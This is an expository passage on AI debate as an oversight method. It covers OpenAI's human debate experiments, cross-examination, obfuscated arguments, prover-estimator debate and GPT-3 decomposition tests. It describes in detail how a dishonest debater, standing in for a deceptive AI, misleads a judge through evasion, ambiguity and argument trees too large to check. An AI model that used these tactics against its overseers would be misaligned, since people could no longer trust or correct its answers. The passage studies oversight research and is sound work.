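While Ought was shrinking its argument trees, a team at OpenAI was running live debates between people and trying to make them go deeper. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), a talk given that April, had described debates of 20 to 100 statements. Irving expected a threshold of reasoning ability below which a judge would be useless or worse, and above which a judge could oversee much stronger debaters. He guessed that people are close to this threshold, and he wanted to test them on questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

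*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the experiments went in the second half of 2019. Free-text debates failed, so the team wrote rules that forced each round to go down to a single disputed point and limited how many times this could happen.

### Physics questions and a 90% target

Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. The honest debater defended the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost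 nothing, so the melted ice fills the space the cube had taken up below the surface.

The team also tried debates about a text that only the debaters could read in full, as in Ought's games. It preferred physics problems because they require the judge to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts.

Good questions were hard to find. Smart judges had to get them wrong often, debaters had to get them right reliably, and no single insight could settle them. A question about slinkies caused trouble because nobody on the team could easily explain the behavior shown in videos, so a debater could only have pointed to the video. Other questions looked fine until somebody prepared the dishonest side and found a reasonable case for a second answer. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a remedy from the following year, in which debaters could ask a "question-definer", who saw neither the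 debate nor the answer, what the problem's wording meant.

The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

The team originally planned a more conventional experiment that would show transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. One was the judge's answer before seeing any argument, and the other was the answer after reading a single explanation, which might be for the right or the wrong answer, much as in consultancy. The 90% target was much quicker to check, so the team could change the rules after a few debates. Barnes and colleagues also wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, rather than one that only statistics could reveal. But without the baselines, it's impossible to say whether their judges did better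 than they would have with no debate.

### Why free text went in circles

In the first format, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with little other structure. The Mechanical Turk workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, six times the later target.

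The honest debater often couldn't keep the debate focused on a flaw, as the theory requires. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or complain that it was too vague to answer. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what that meant, then added a new question about something else. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. Both sides often repeated their most convincing points in slightly different words, so a debate could run for more rounds and still have a depth of zero.

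In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes argued that the cause was more fundamental than poor reading. Suppose two physicists discuss a problem the listener doesn't understand at all, and each says the other has made a mistake. The listener may follow every sentence and still not know which alleged mistake to look into.

The dishonest debater could also do well by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, so that every later claim could be true and the conclusion still wrong. An honest debater who could only attack this breakdown did worse than one who presented their own argument. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, pointed out that competitive policy debate is known for similar asymmetries between attack and defence. The team therefore decided that both sides should write at the same time, make a positive case, and get to attack the other's case.

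### One objection at a time

The rules at the end of 2019 divided the debate into rounds. Each round is about a claim and an objection to it, with one debater defending each, and has these steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument made up of two to four supporting claims. The argument, including the claim or objection at the top, can have at most 250 characters.
2. Both debaters object to parts of the other's argument, or to the way its parts fit together. They can make as many objections as they like within another 250 characters.
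3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and the depth limit falls by one.
5. If the limit has reached zero, or nobody has challenged an objection, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

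Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge doesn't score the earlier rounds but can read them to find out what the words mean.

Under these limits, depth adds little reading for the judge. A round has at most 1,000 characters, not counting cross-examination, which the team added to deal with ambiguity. A debate with a depth limit of five has at most six rounds, or 6,000 characters. That is around a thousand words, which most people could read within the ten minutes. The limits leave much less room for branching. A debater who uses four supporting claims has an average of 50 characters per claim, including the claim at the top, which is just enough for "The water level stays the same when the ice melts." Debaters could save space by numbering text and referring to it later by number.

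A depth limit of five allows up to five recursions, but not all of them need to move down to a supporting claim. If the objection is that the supporting claims don't establish the conclusion, the next round is about that inference and still counts toward the limit. The limit also doesn't ensure that the last claim is simple enough to judge.

To make it easier for judges to decide between two arguments about unfamiliar physics, the team told them to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. Under this assumption, a debater caught in a lie should lose, and anything both debaters accept is true. The rule is fair as long as one debater really is honest. Barnes and colleagues worried that it could cause problems in training AI debaters, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a mostly dishonest debater little reason to become slightly more honest.

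They were less happy with their instructions for debates that ended early because of concessions. The judge was supposed to assume that a conceded objection was probably valid, but a debater might concede for tactical reasons. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better chance than that, even a bad one. The honest debater may then prefer to concede the bad objection, because making it the subject of the whole debate would be riskier.

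### Who chooses the branch

The rules did not specify who chooses among the challenged objections, so the team provisionally let the dishonest debater choose, to be conservative. In Ought's Most Interesting Branch, by contrast, both experts had to agree on the path.

The honest debater can still win despite this choice. Suppose Bob makes a false claim and Alice objects. Bob can steer the debate away from his claim by choosing one of his own objections to Alice's argument, but he then has to win a round arguing against something true. If the rules work, Alice should win on either branch. Bob still has an advantage, because he can pick the branch where the truth is hardest to explain in 250 characters.

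Another possibility is to let the judge choose which objection to follow. Barnes told Filan that judges would be guessing, because they can't know which objection is sound until they have seen where it leads. The debaters do know, so a good rule would use their knowledge.

The 2020 version of the rules tried to stop debates from going on indefinitely. According to Barnes and Christiano, choosing at random between the two debaters' preferences had allowed a dishonest debater to ask the same question again whenever they had control, so the debate might never reach anything the judge understood. Under the new rule, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the branch. If only one debater was willing to do so, that debater chose. If both were willing, one was picked at random, and if neither was, the debate ended.

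For example, suppose a debater loses one point for each choice and gains ten for winning. If Bob's argument has a flaw five levels down and Alice knows where it is, she can spend five points to reach it and still come out ahead. Bob can also spend points searching Alice's argument, but if it has no flaw, he never earns them back. The length of the debate then depends on whether either debater thinks another level is worth a point.

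### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the 2019 rules with a false claim about prime numbers. Bob is the dishonest debater and Alice is honest.

| Round | Bob's claim | Alice's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one |

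The four primes between 10 and 20 are 11, 13, 17 and 19. Bob's total of nine therefore requires five primes up to 10, but there are only 2, 3, 5 and 7. Alice objects to that count, which becomes the subject of the second round.

Bob now splits the numbers up to 10 into two intervals, and he can evade a challenge because the word "between" is ambiguous. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the upper interval contains two primes, 5 and 7. But 5 also belongs to the lower interval, so he reaches a total of five only by counting it twice. If the upper interval excludes 5, it contains only one prime, 7.

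Alice has to know which meaning he intends before she decides what to attack. If he includes 5, she should object that his two counts don't add up to the total. Otherwise, she should object to the count for the upper interval. She asks him outside the main debate, and he says he means numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. She attacks the count, which leads to the third round. No challenged objection remains after that, so the judge only has to count the primes among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

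The example has three rounds and two recursions, and it ends with a claim that almost anyone could check. The team made it up to explain the rules, so it is weak evidence of how often the physics debates ended in a claim that easy to check. Irving and colleagues' debate about the primes below 1,024 used the same kind of splitting, but nobody disputed what each interval meant.

### What "the iceberg's displacement" means

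Ambiguity became a serious problem once debates recursed. A judge who sees only a small piece of an argument lacks much of the context needed to understand its words, and 250 characters leave little room to explain them again.

In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble in an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air bubble or the ice alone. If it means both, the total amount of water displaced stays the same, so nothing spills. If it means the ice alone, more ice does end up below the waterline because water has replaced the air in the bubble, but the water level still doesn't rise.

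If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say they meant only the ice. If the honest debater denies that water spills over, the dishonest debater can say they meant the whole iceberg. Each answer seems reasonable on its own, and the judge of the last round focuses on only one of them. People often call this tactic a motte-and-bailey, where someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

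The phrase could be read in other ways. "Displacement" could refer to the volume of ice under water or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" also had two meanings, because the buoyancy of air makes the iceberg press down with slightly less force than its mass would suggest.

The honest debater could try to explain the trick to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. A one-sentence explanation they wrote takes up about 220 of the 250 characters. The judge also couldn't rule against whoever had been ambiguous, because at this length an honest debater is bound to be ambiguous sometimes too. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

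Their theoretical example suggests that it also gets worse with depth. In the example, a long computation uses so much memory that the judge could never read its full state at any one moment. Bob claims a wrong final result and describes the halfway state only vaguely. Alice knows the exact starting state and Bob's exact result, so she can work out which halfway state follows from the start and which would lead to his result. These two states must differ in at least one bit. She asks Bob about that bit, and his answer tells her which half contains the error.

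A level or two further down, the descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be so vague that each fits an enormous number of exact states. Alice can then keep recursing, but she can't practically ask enough questions to learn which half to attack.

### Cross-examination

The team responded by letting a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. Researchers can save a copy of a trained model when it makes a statement. The debater can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument has come under attack.

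Barnes had first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was unworkable because an opponent could ask about too many things. She told Filan that Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested instead asking a version of the debater without the knowledge it gained later.

Under the 2019 rules, a debater could cross-examine instead of making an argument. The question and the answer could each be up to 200 characters long. The debater could ask fresh copies the question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer helped most. The judge spent no time on the other exchanges.

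In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater can accept that the displacement increases and attack the step to water spilling over. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater can attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater would rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the evasion to the judge.

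Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater much. If each copy is equally likely to give either meaning, ten copies will contradict one another about 99.8% of the time. If each copy gives the same meaning nine times in ten, ten copies will still contradict one another about 65% of the time, and the honest debater also learns which answer to expect. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

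In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. This assumes each debater knows everything the other knows, including how the other would answer a question, which is plausible for two copies of one model but not for two people. Like the PSPACE result, it also assumes unlimited computing power, but the team had already come across an argument about water pressure that was too confusing for either side to refute.

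### Substitutes for copying a person

Since nobody can save a copy of a human debater, the team devised two substitutes. The first was to replay part of the debate. If Bob answers a question in a way Alice didn't expect, they return to the round in which he made the original statement. He confirms what he meant, and Alice can choose a different line of attack. This needs a lot of good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back. Barnes and colleagues admitted that such a debate could take exponentially long, though it would finish quickly if both players kept to the spirit of the rules.

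The second substitute gave each debater a partner, who left the room at the start. The debaters wrote notes about what they meant. If Alice suspected that Bob had changed his meaning to suit the later debate, Bob's partner read everything up to the original statement and answered the same question. Alice's partner then read the whole debate and both answers, and guessed which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess was correct, Alice's team won the debate.

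The researchers hadn't tested this version, and a reader of the report by Barnes and colleagues soon found a problem with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a debating team with less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should make the accusation whether or not it is true. Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 version leaves out the guessing. The partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the questions, which gives debaters a reason to write clear notes.

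### How far the debates got

Barnes and colleagues reported no overall win rate for either format, so there is no way to tell how close the structured debates came to the 90% target. They also did not give the number of debates or judges, the depth limit's value, or a table of the depths reached, and Barnes's 2021 interview has none of these figures. The rules set the branching at two to four supporting claims for each side in each round, but the typical depth is unknown.

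The evidence for the failures is stronger than the evidence for the improvements. The team mostly tested the rules on itself, looking for problems it could fix, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. A few convincing wins by dishonest debaters before able judges are enough to show that free text has a weakness, but not how common it is. The claim that cross-examination seemed to help in practice is harder to assess because it rests on several examples and the researchers' own impressions.

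In August 2020, Barnes was preparing a stricter test. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for people with good physics knowledge and a talent for deception to play the dishonest side. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour. Judges would have five minutes for the final round, half the earlier limit for a whole debate. To qualify as a judge during this period, a person had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. If the dishonest debaters couldn't find a way to win, Barnes planned to recruit more of them or offer prizes.

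## OpenAI's 2020 argument trees and errors that nobody could locate

By December 2020, OpenAI's rules for debates between people dealt with evasion, ambiguity and endless loops, but Barnes and Christiano had found a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with what Barnes called an obfuscated argument, a tree of claims so large that neither side could find the mistake in it. Both debaters knew the answer was wrong, so the honest one could be certain that the argument contained a mistake without being able to identify it.

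### The size of an honest argument

Honest arguments can be large, so size alone is not a reliable sign that an argument is dishonest. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of the honest argument trees for their physics questions. Two of these trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. Another, for a problem called "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf in only one branch. Barnes and Christiano did not give the depth or branching of any of the trees.

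An honest debater with the right answer could still lose on a single node. In "Three bergs", the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on node 9, because the person who wrote it hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

The debaters almost agreed at the leaves of the two larger trees, where their largest disagreement was about 100% versus 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

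The difference between 96% and 99% is small for one claim but large for a whole argument. Suppose an argument works only if every step is correct, and that the steps are independent. The chance that the whole argument is correct is then:

| Chance that each step is correct | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 29% | 9% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% |

If an argument has 30 independent steps, its conclusion is probably wrong when each step is 96% likely to be true and probably right when each is 99% likely. So a judge who can't tell 96% from 99% at a leaf can't tell which way to rule on the argument. Real steps are not independent, since several may rest on the same assumption about buoyancy, so the true figures are less extreme. But the trees were also unfinished, and a complete one would have had more than 60 nodes.

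### Scoring a claim that is 98% likely

When debaters state probabilities, a judge who simply picks the better answer would reward exaggeration, and debaters trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Such a claim turns out to be true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater looks more accurate.

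Barnes and Christiano replaced the single winner with a score that measures how much the evidence favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points by exaggerating in each of the 98 cases but loses about 5.3 points in each of the other two, for a net loss of 8.6 points over 100 debates.

The same kind of score shows why judges needed so much confidence. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest debater says 96%, a judge who is 98% sure of the claim is nearly halfway between them, but the score favours the dishonest debater. The judge must be more than 98.9% sure for the honest debater to win, because near certainty the more confident debater loses far more than the cautious one if the claim is false.

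A second change dealt with claims that depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater's argument needs both A and B, and the honest debater knows that they can't both be true but not which one is false. If the honest debater gives each claim a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under the 2020 rules, the honest debater says that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true. The judge can then see that the argument fails even though nobody has identified the false claim.

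That works for two claims side by side, but once the debate moves down to one of many claims, the honest debater can only say that that claim has a small chance of being false.

### What the honest debater and the judge see

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem by asking whether RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge, has any factors besides one and itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows it does, without finding the factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a dividing point and claims that there are no factors below it and none above it.

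The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but to say which, they would have to know roughly where a factor is. If they could always do that, they could keep narrowing the range until they had factored the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong, but that they don't know which.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the primality example to defeat debate, because a judge might accept that a proof about primality testing is much easier to check than a search for factors, and so give more weight to finding no mistake in the proof. Judges had no such clue with the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano thought that for every physics question they had been studying, a dishonest debater could make an argument of this kind that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. They published three such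 trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At all the early branch points, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and looking at every node seemed to be the only way to find it.

The honest and dishonest cases look almost identical to the judge. In both, one debater says a complicated argument is very unlikely to contain a serious mistake, and the other says it probably contains one somewhere. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

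The judge therefore learns very little from checking one step. Suppose the judge thinks a tree with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false leaf. If the judge checks a random leaf and finds it true, the estimated chance of a false leaf should fall only from 50% to 49.98%.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of a dishonest argument. An argument that differs from how the debater reached the conclusion isn't necessarily dishonest, because an honest expert often relies on intuition and shortcuts, and has to construct a different, longer argument for a judge who lacks them. Length and dependence on many separate steps aren't reliable signs either, because the honest trees had both.

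### The chance of reaching the error

If every claim has two supporting claims and one of the 2^d leaves at depth d is false, a debater who chooses branches at random reaches the false leaf with probability 2^-d. That is about 3% at a depth of five and 0.1% at a depth of ten. At a depth of ten, the debater would need about 710 independent debates for an even chance of reaching it at least once.

Deducting points for recursion stops debates from looping but doesn't solve this problem. If a debater loses one point for each choice of branch and earns ten for a win, an honest debater who has to guess at each of five forks gives up five points for a one in 32 chance of winning, which is worth about 0.3 points. It therefore makes sense not to recurse, and if the opponent doesn't recurse either, the debate ends far above anything the judge can check.

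The team had already run into the problem in 2019, in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any good argument for a different answer would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy.

The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, assuming no change in height or loss of energy. This seemed to mean that the pressure was higher in one of the pipes, so water would squirt farther from it. Barnes, the honest debater, was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

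A judge might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, and then the honest side would have won. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because comparing two large arguments is unlikely to work in a field the judge doesn't understand.

They also gave a mathematical example in which the false argument contains many errors. The debaters can count things exactly in small intervals but have to estimate in large ones. They also know the exact total for one very large interval, and the dishonest debater overstates it by 1,000. The debaters then repeatedly halve the interval. Since neither knows the exact count for either half, the honest debater can't tell which is more inflated and must choose at random.

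Each choice discards about half of the remaining errors. If an argument starts with 1,000 errors, the interval under dispute contains an average of about one error after ten halvings and about one thousandth of an error after 20. In general, the honest debater will probably miss every error if there are many more halvings than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors, which is about ten for 1,000 errors.

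It is therefore not enough for a debate to end in a simple claim. The judge can easily count the final interval, but will probably find that the dishonest debater's figure for it is correct.

### Which arguments can be trusted

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if they could find its flaws by choosing branches at random. This is possible if the argument is small enough for random choices to find a single flaw, or so robust that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false. Such an argument could still be too large for a person to understand unaided, but it might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters.

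For debaters limited to computations in P, Barnes and Christiano expected the method to reach only MA, the class of problems with written proofs that a fast judge can check using some random choices. This was much weaker than the PSPACE and NEXP results, which assume debaters with unlimited computation. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be too hard for real debaters. The new observation was that this difficulty came up in ordinary debates between people, and that a dishonest debater could cause it deliberately.

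This problem matters because experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer that they can't prove to a layperson step by step. Their reasoning is short because it uses concepts they trust partly from experience. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions couldn't be justified by arguments that were small or robust enough. They suggested looking for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each conclusion through debate.

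The evidence for the problem is a few worked trees and the researchers' experience. Barnes and Christiano didn't report how many debates they ran, how often an honest debater failed to find the mistake, or how often judges chose the wrong answer. A reader asked in the comments on their report whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, and they hadn't done so systematically. So some of these mistakes may have been hard to locate only for the people taking part, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to subjects other than physics puzzles.

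### Arguing about the argument

The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but the honest debater might not be able to give a reason the judge could follow. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. The feeling may be accurate, but it comes from experience and is hard to break into smaller claims.

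Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments at the start. If the honest debater then quoted an unsupported statement, the dishonest one would have to quote the sentences that support it. This works, and the reply described it as close to how debate might run in practice. But the debaters would have to be able to write down the entire argument, which rules out the hope of checking a huge tree by following one path.

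*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to test whether a debater can answer the subquestions. Suppose a debater says that a large number has no factors in any of several intervals. The opponent could multiply two primes, keep them secret, and ask a fresh copy of the debater the same kind of question about the product. Because the opponent knows the primes, it can expose a false answer.

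The test works only if the opponent can make a question with a known answer that looks just like the real ones. Making such a question is easy with factoring but computationally hard for some other problems, including one based on cryptographic hash functions. A reader also objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". That answer would count against the copy only if someone showed that the two questions were about equally difficult, and there was no good way to do this in general.

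A commenter on the 2024 post was more optimistic. An obfuscated argument requires a small chance of error spread over many leaves, and the commenter suggested that this may be possible only in circumstances a judge could learn to recognise.

### Prover-estimator debate

In earlier debate protocols, the honest debater loses if they can't locate the flaw in a false argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed this rule so that the debater who made the argument loses if neither side can locate a flaw. The paper's result is a mathematical proof, but researchers have since tried the protocol with trained models.

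Alice is the prover, who answers the question and may be honest or dishonest. Bob is the estimator, who only assigns probabilities. After Bob has estimated how likely the original claim is to be true, each round goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
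4. Alice gains points if these probabilities disagree with Bob's previous estimate in the direction she named, and loses points if they disagree in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the score compares Bob's estimate with this judgment. Later rounds are worth more.

Alice might split a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, without either debater knowing which. Bob can consistently say that the claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. She will probably choose a true subclaim, for which Bob is off by only ten percentage points, and if she does the same one level down, he will be off by about one point. She gains almost nothing from an argument that would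 have defeated the honest debater under the 2020 rules.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program with all its logic in one giant function. A reviewer may be unable to point to a bug but can still say there probably is one. The programmer can't easily show that this estimate is too pessimistic.

The harder case for the protocol is an honest Alice facing a dishonest Bob. If Bob says that a true claim is false and keeps defending this error as the debate goes deeper, the human judge exposes him at the end. If he instead returns to accurate estimates at some point, his estimates become inconsistent, and Alice earns more from predicting this than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

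If an argument depends on many subclaims that must all be true, Bob's one way out is to cast a little doubt on each. Together, his estimates make the main claim look very unlikely, though none of them is far wrong. This resembles the honest physics trees, where a disagreement between 100% and 96% at a leaf could decide whether the whole argument was believable.

### The price of a stable argument

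To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest Alice to find a stable argument. They measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of differing from what Alice says, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

In Li and colleagues' example of 99 papers, ρ is about four if Alice says two thirds of them support her claim, and 50 if she says only 50 do. It would be 99 if her claim needed the support of every paper. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, so an argument that needs all 99 papers saves no work compared with reading every leaf.

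This matches the problem from 2020, when the physics arguments were unstable because they were long chains in which one mistake could undermine the conclusion. The 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems and can't avoid this obstacle either. Its incentives are simpler, though, because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does, while the estimator's best strategy in the 2025 protocol depends on how the prover plays.

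Without a stable argument, an honest Alice may lose even when both debaters know she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because a dishonest Alice doesn't benefit either. However, some correct answers become impossible to defend. They suggest that models might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and use debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

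Alice also has to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up, and Bob needs access to the same knowledge. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving said that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Two copies of the same model might meet this requirement for shared knowledge more easily than two people would. The human judgments at the bottom of the tree also have to be accurate, and Irving acknowledged that a systematic bias in them could make the result unsafe even before debate is involved.

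Bob's task may require a lot of computation. The proof guarantees that a good enough strategy exists, but the bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 134 million for nine. A trained model might find a strategy that needs much less computation. But Alice usually makes an argument more stable by adding independent evidence, which adds subclaims, and each one multiplies the factor by eight.

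The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given earlier ones. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors, corrected the definition to use each subclaim's overall probability. The revised proof dates from July 2026, after most of the public discussion of the protocol.

### What human experiments should show

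Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she called the paper's title a bit misleading and said that the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look the same.

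Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why the result wasn't a bigger advance. Barnes saw two reasons for hope, but the theorem doesn't establish either. First, the problem may be rare in practice. She thought it plausible that her honest debaters had used poor tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Second, someone may find a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw, if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so a long proof made of such lemmas may deserve trust even though every step has to hold.

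Brown-Cohen and Irving argued for the first of these hopes. They held that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, because a debater can go by what most of the evidence supports. But somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is independent, and they left open whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can do that.

Only experiments can show how often debaters find such evidence. Barnes wanted these experiments to use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers who only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, so they have to keep each one cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and thought that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect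 obfuscated arguments at all, and that researchers therefore hadn't studied such arguments enough.

Barnes's standard would make an experiment more likely to run into obfuscated arguments, because a shallow debate may end before anyone builds a large argument tree. But the experiment would still need a baseline, which OpenAI's 2019 debates lacked. To measure how common obfuscated arguments are, researchers would also need to record how often an honest debater knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

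For such a test, Pfau proposed questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters can see the book's proof. A dishonest debater may offer a correct proof that the book doesn't use, so checking each step isn't enough. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof would be natural in such a book, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

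## Recursive decomposition carried out by language models

Ought's trees grew slowly because a person had to answer every question. Language models can answer in seconds, so once they could handle the subtasks, researchers could build trees with hundreds of nodes. Researchers could also choose tasks with known answers and count the mistakes. Most of these experiments had no opposing debater, so they tested the task decomposition that recursive debate relies on, not debate itself.

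### Nested arithmetic with GPT-3

The research group EleutherAI ran an early test with OpenAI's GPT-3. The model was bad at arithmetic, so the group gave it expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, which it had to solve starting from the innermost parentheses. In one condition, GPT-3 saw ten examples with every step written out and then wrote its own steps. In another, it saw only problems with their answers and had to answer directly.

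| Depth | Correct, step by step | Expected if errors were independent | Correct, direct answer | Malformed working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 39% | 44% | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 17% | 29% | 2% | 46% |

The expected figures assume that the number of operations is proportional to depth and that GPT-3 gets each operation right equally often. EleutherAI didn't say how many operations the expressions at each depth had, only that the number that had to be done in sequence was at least equal to the depth. It compared depth one to a two-operation test in the GPT-3 paper, and its sample expressions have four operations, which would fit depth two. If each level adds two operations, GPT-3's accuracy per operation fell from 81% to 79% and then 75%.

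Accuracy probably fell faster than independent errors would explain. One reason is that GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the expression at every step, and longer expressions are easier to garble. By depth three, almost half of its answers had the wrong number of steps or couldn't be read as arithmetic, often because of unbalanced brackets.

Writing out the steps still helped a lot at every depth. To check whether this was only because GPT-3 had more time to compute, EleutherAI padded the direct questions with spaces, and accuracy fell slightly.

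GPT-3's steps were less reliable than its final answers would imply. At depth two, 59% of the steps in well-formed answers were wrong, so at most 41% of those answers, or 30% of all answers, can have been free of mistakes. Yet GPT-3 got 39% of all answers right. Some correct answers therefore came from faulty working, unless EleutherAI's measure counts something else.

This was a chain with no branching, and GPT-3 could see all its earlier steps. A second test was closer to factored cognition. GPT-3 had to evaluate functions that each called the previous function twice, and it worked out which values it needed and combined them in separate steps. It got 22%, 5.7% and 0.9% right at depths one, two and three, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% when it answered directly.

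The tree roughly doubles in size with each level, so a steep fall is expected. But the sample prompts that EleutherAI published also contain errors. One defines g(x) as 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3), then lists f(3) and f(7) as the values needed for g(5), when the correct values are f(6) and f(2). If the experiment used prompts like this, GPT-3 was learning from incorrect examples of how to break the problem down.

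On harder word problems with five possible answers, steps made almost no difference, and GPT-3 scored 22% where guessing would give 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions skipped the difficult part, which was deciding what to calculate. Current models do the nested arithmetic easily, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. But *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* found, using nested logical expressions, that small errors still spread through longer chains in later models.

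### Summarising a novel in three levels

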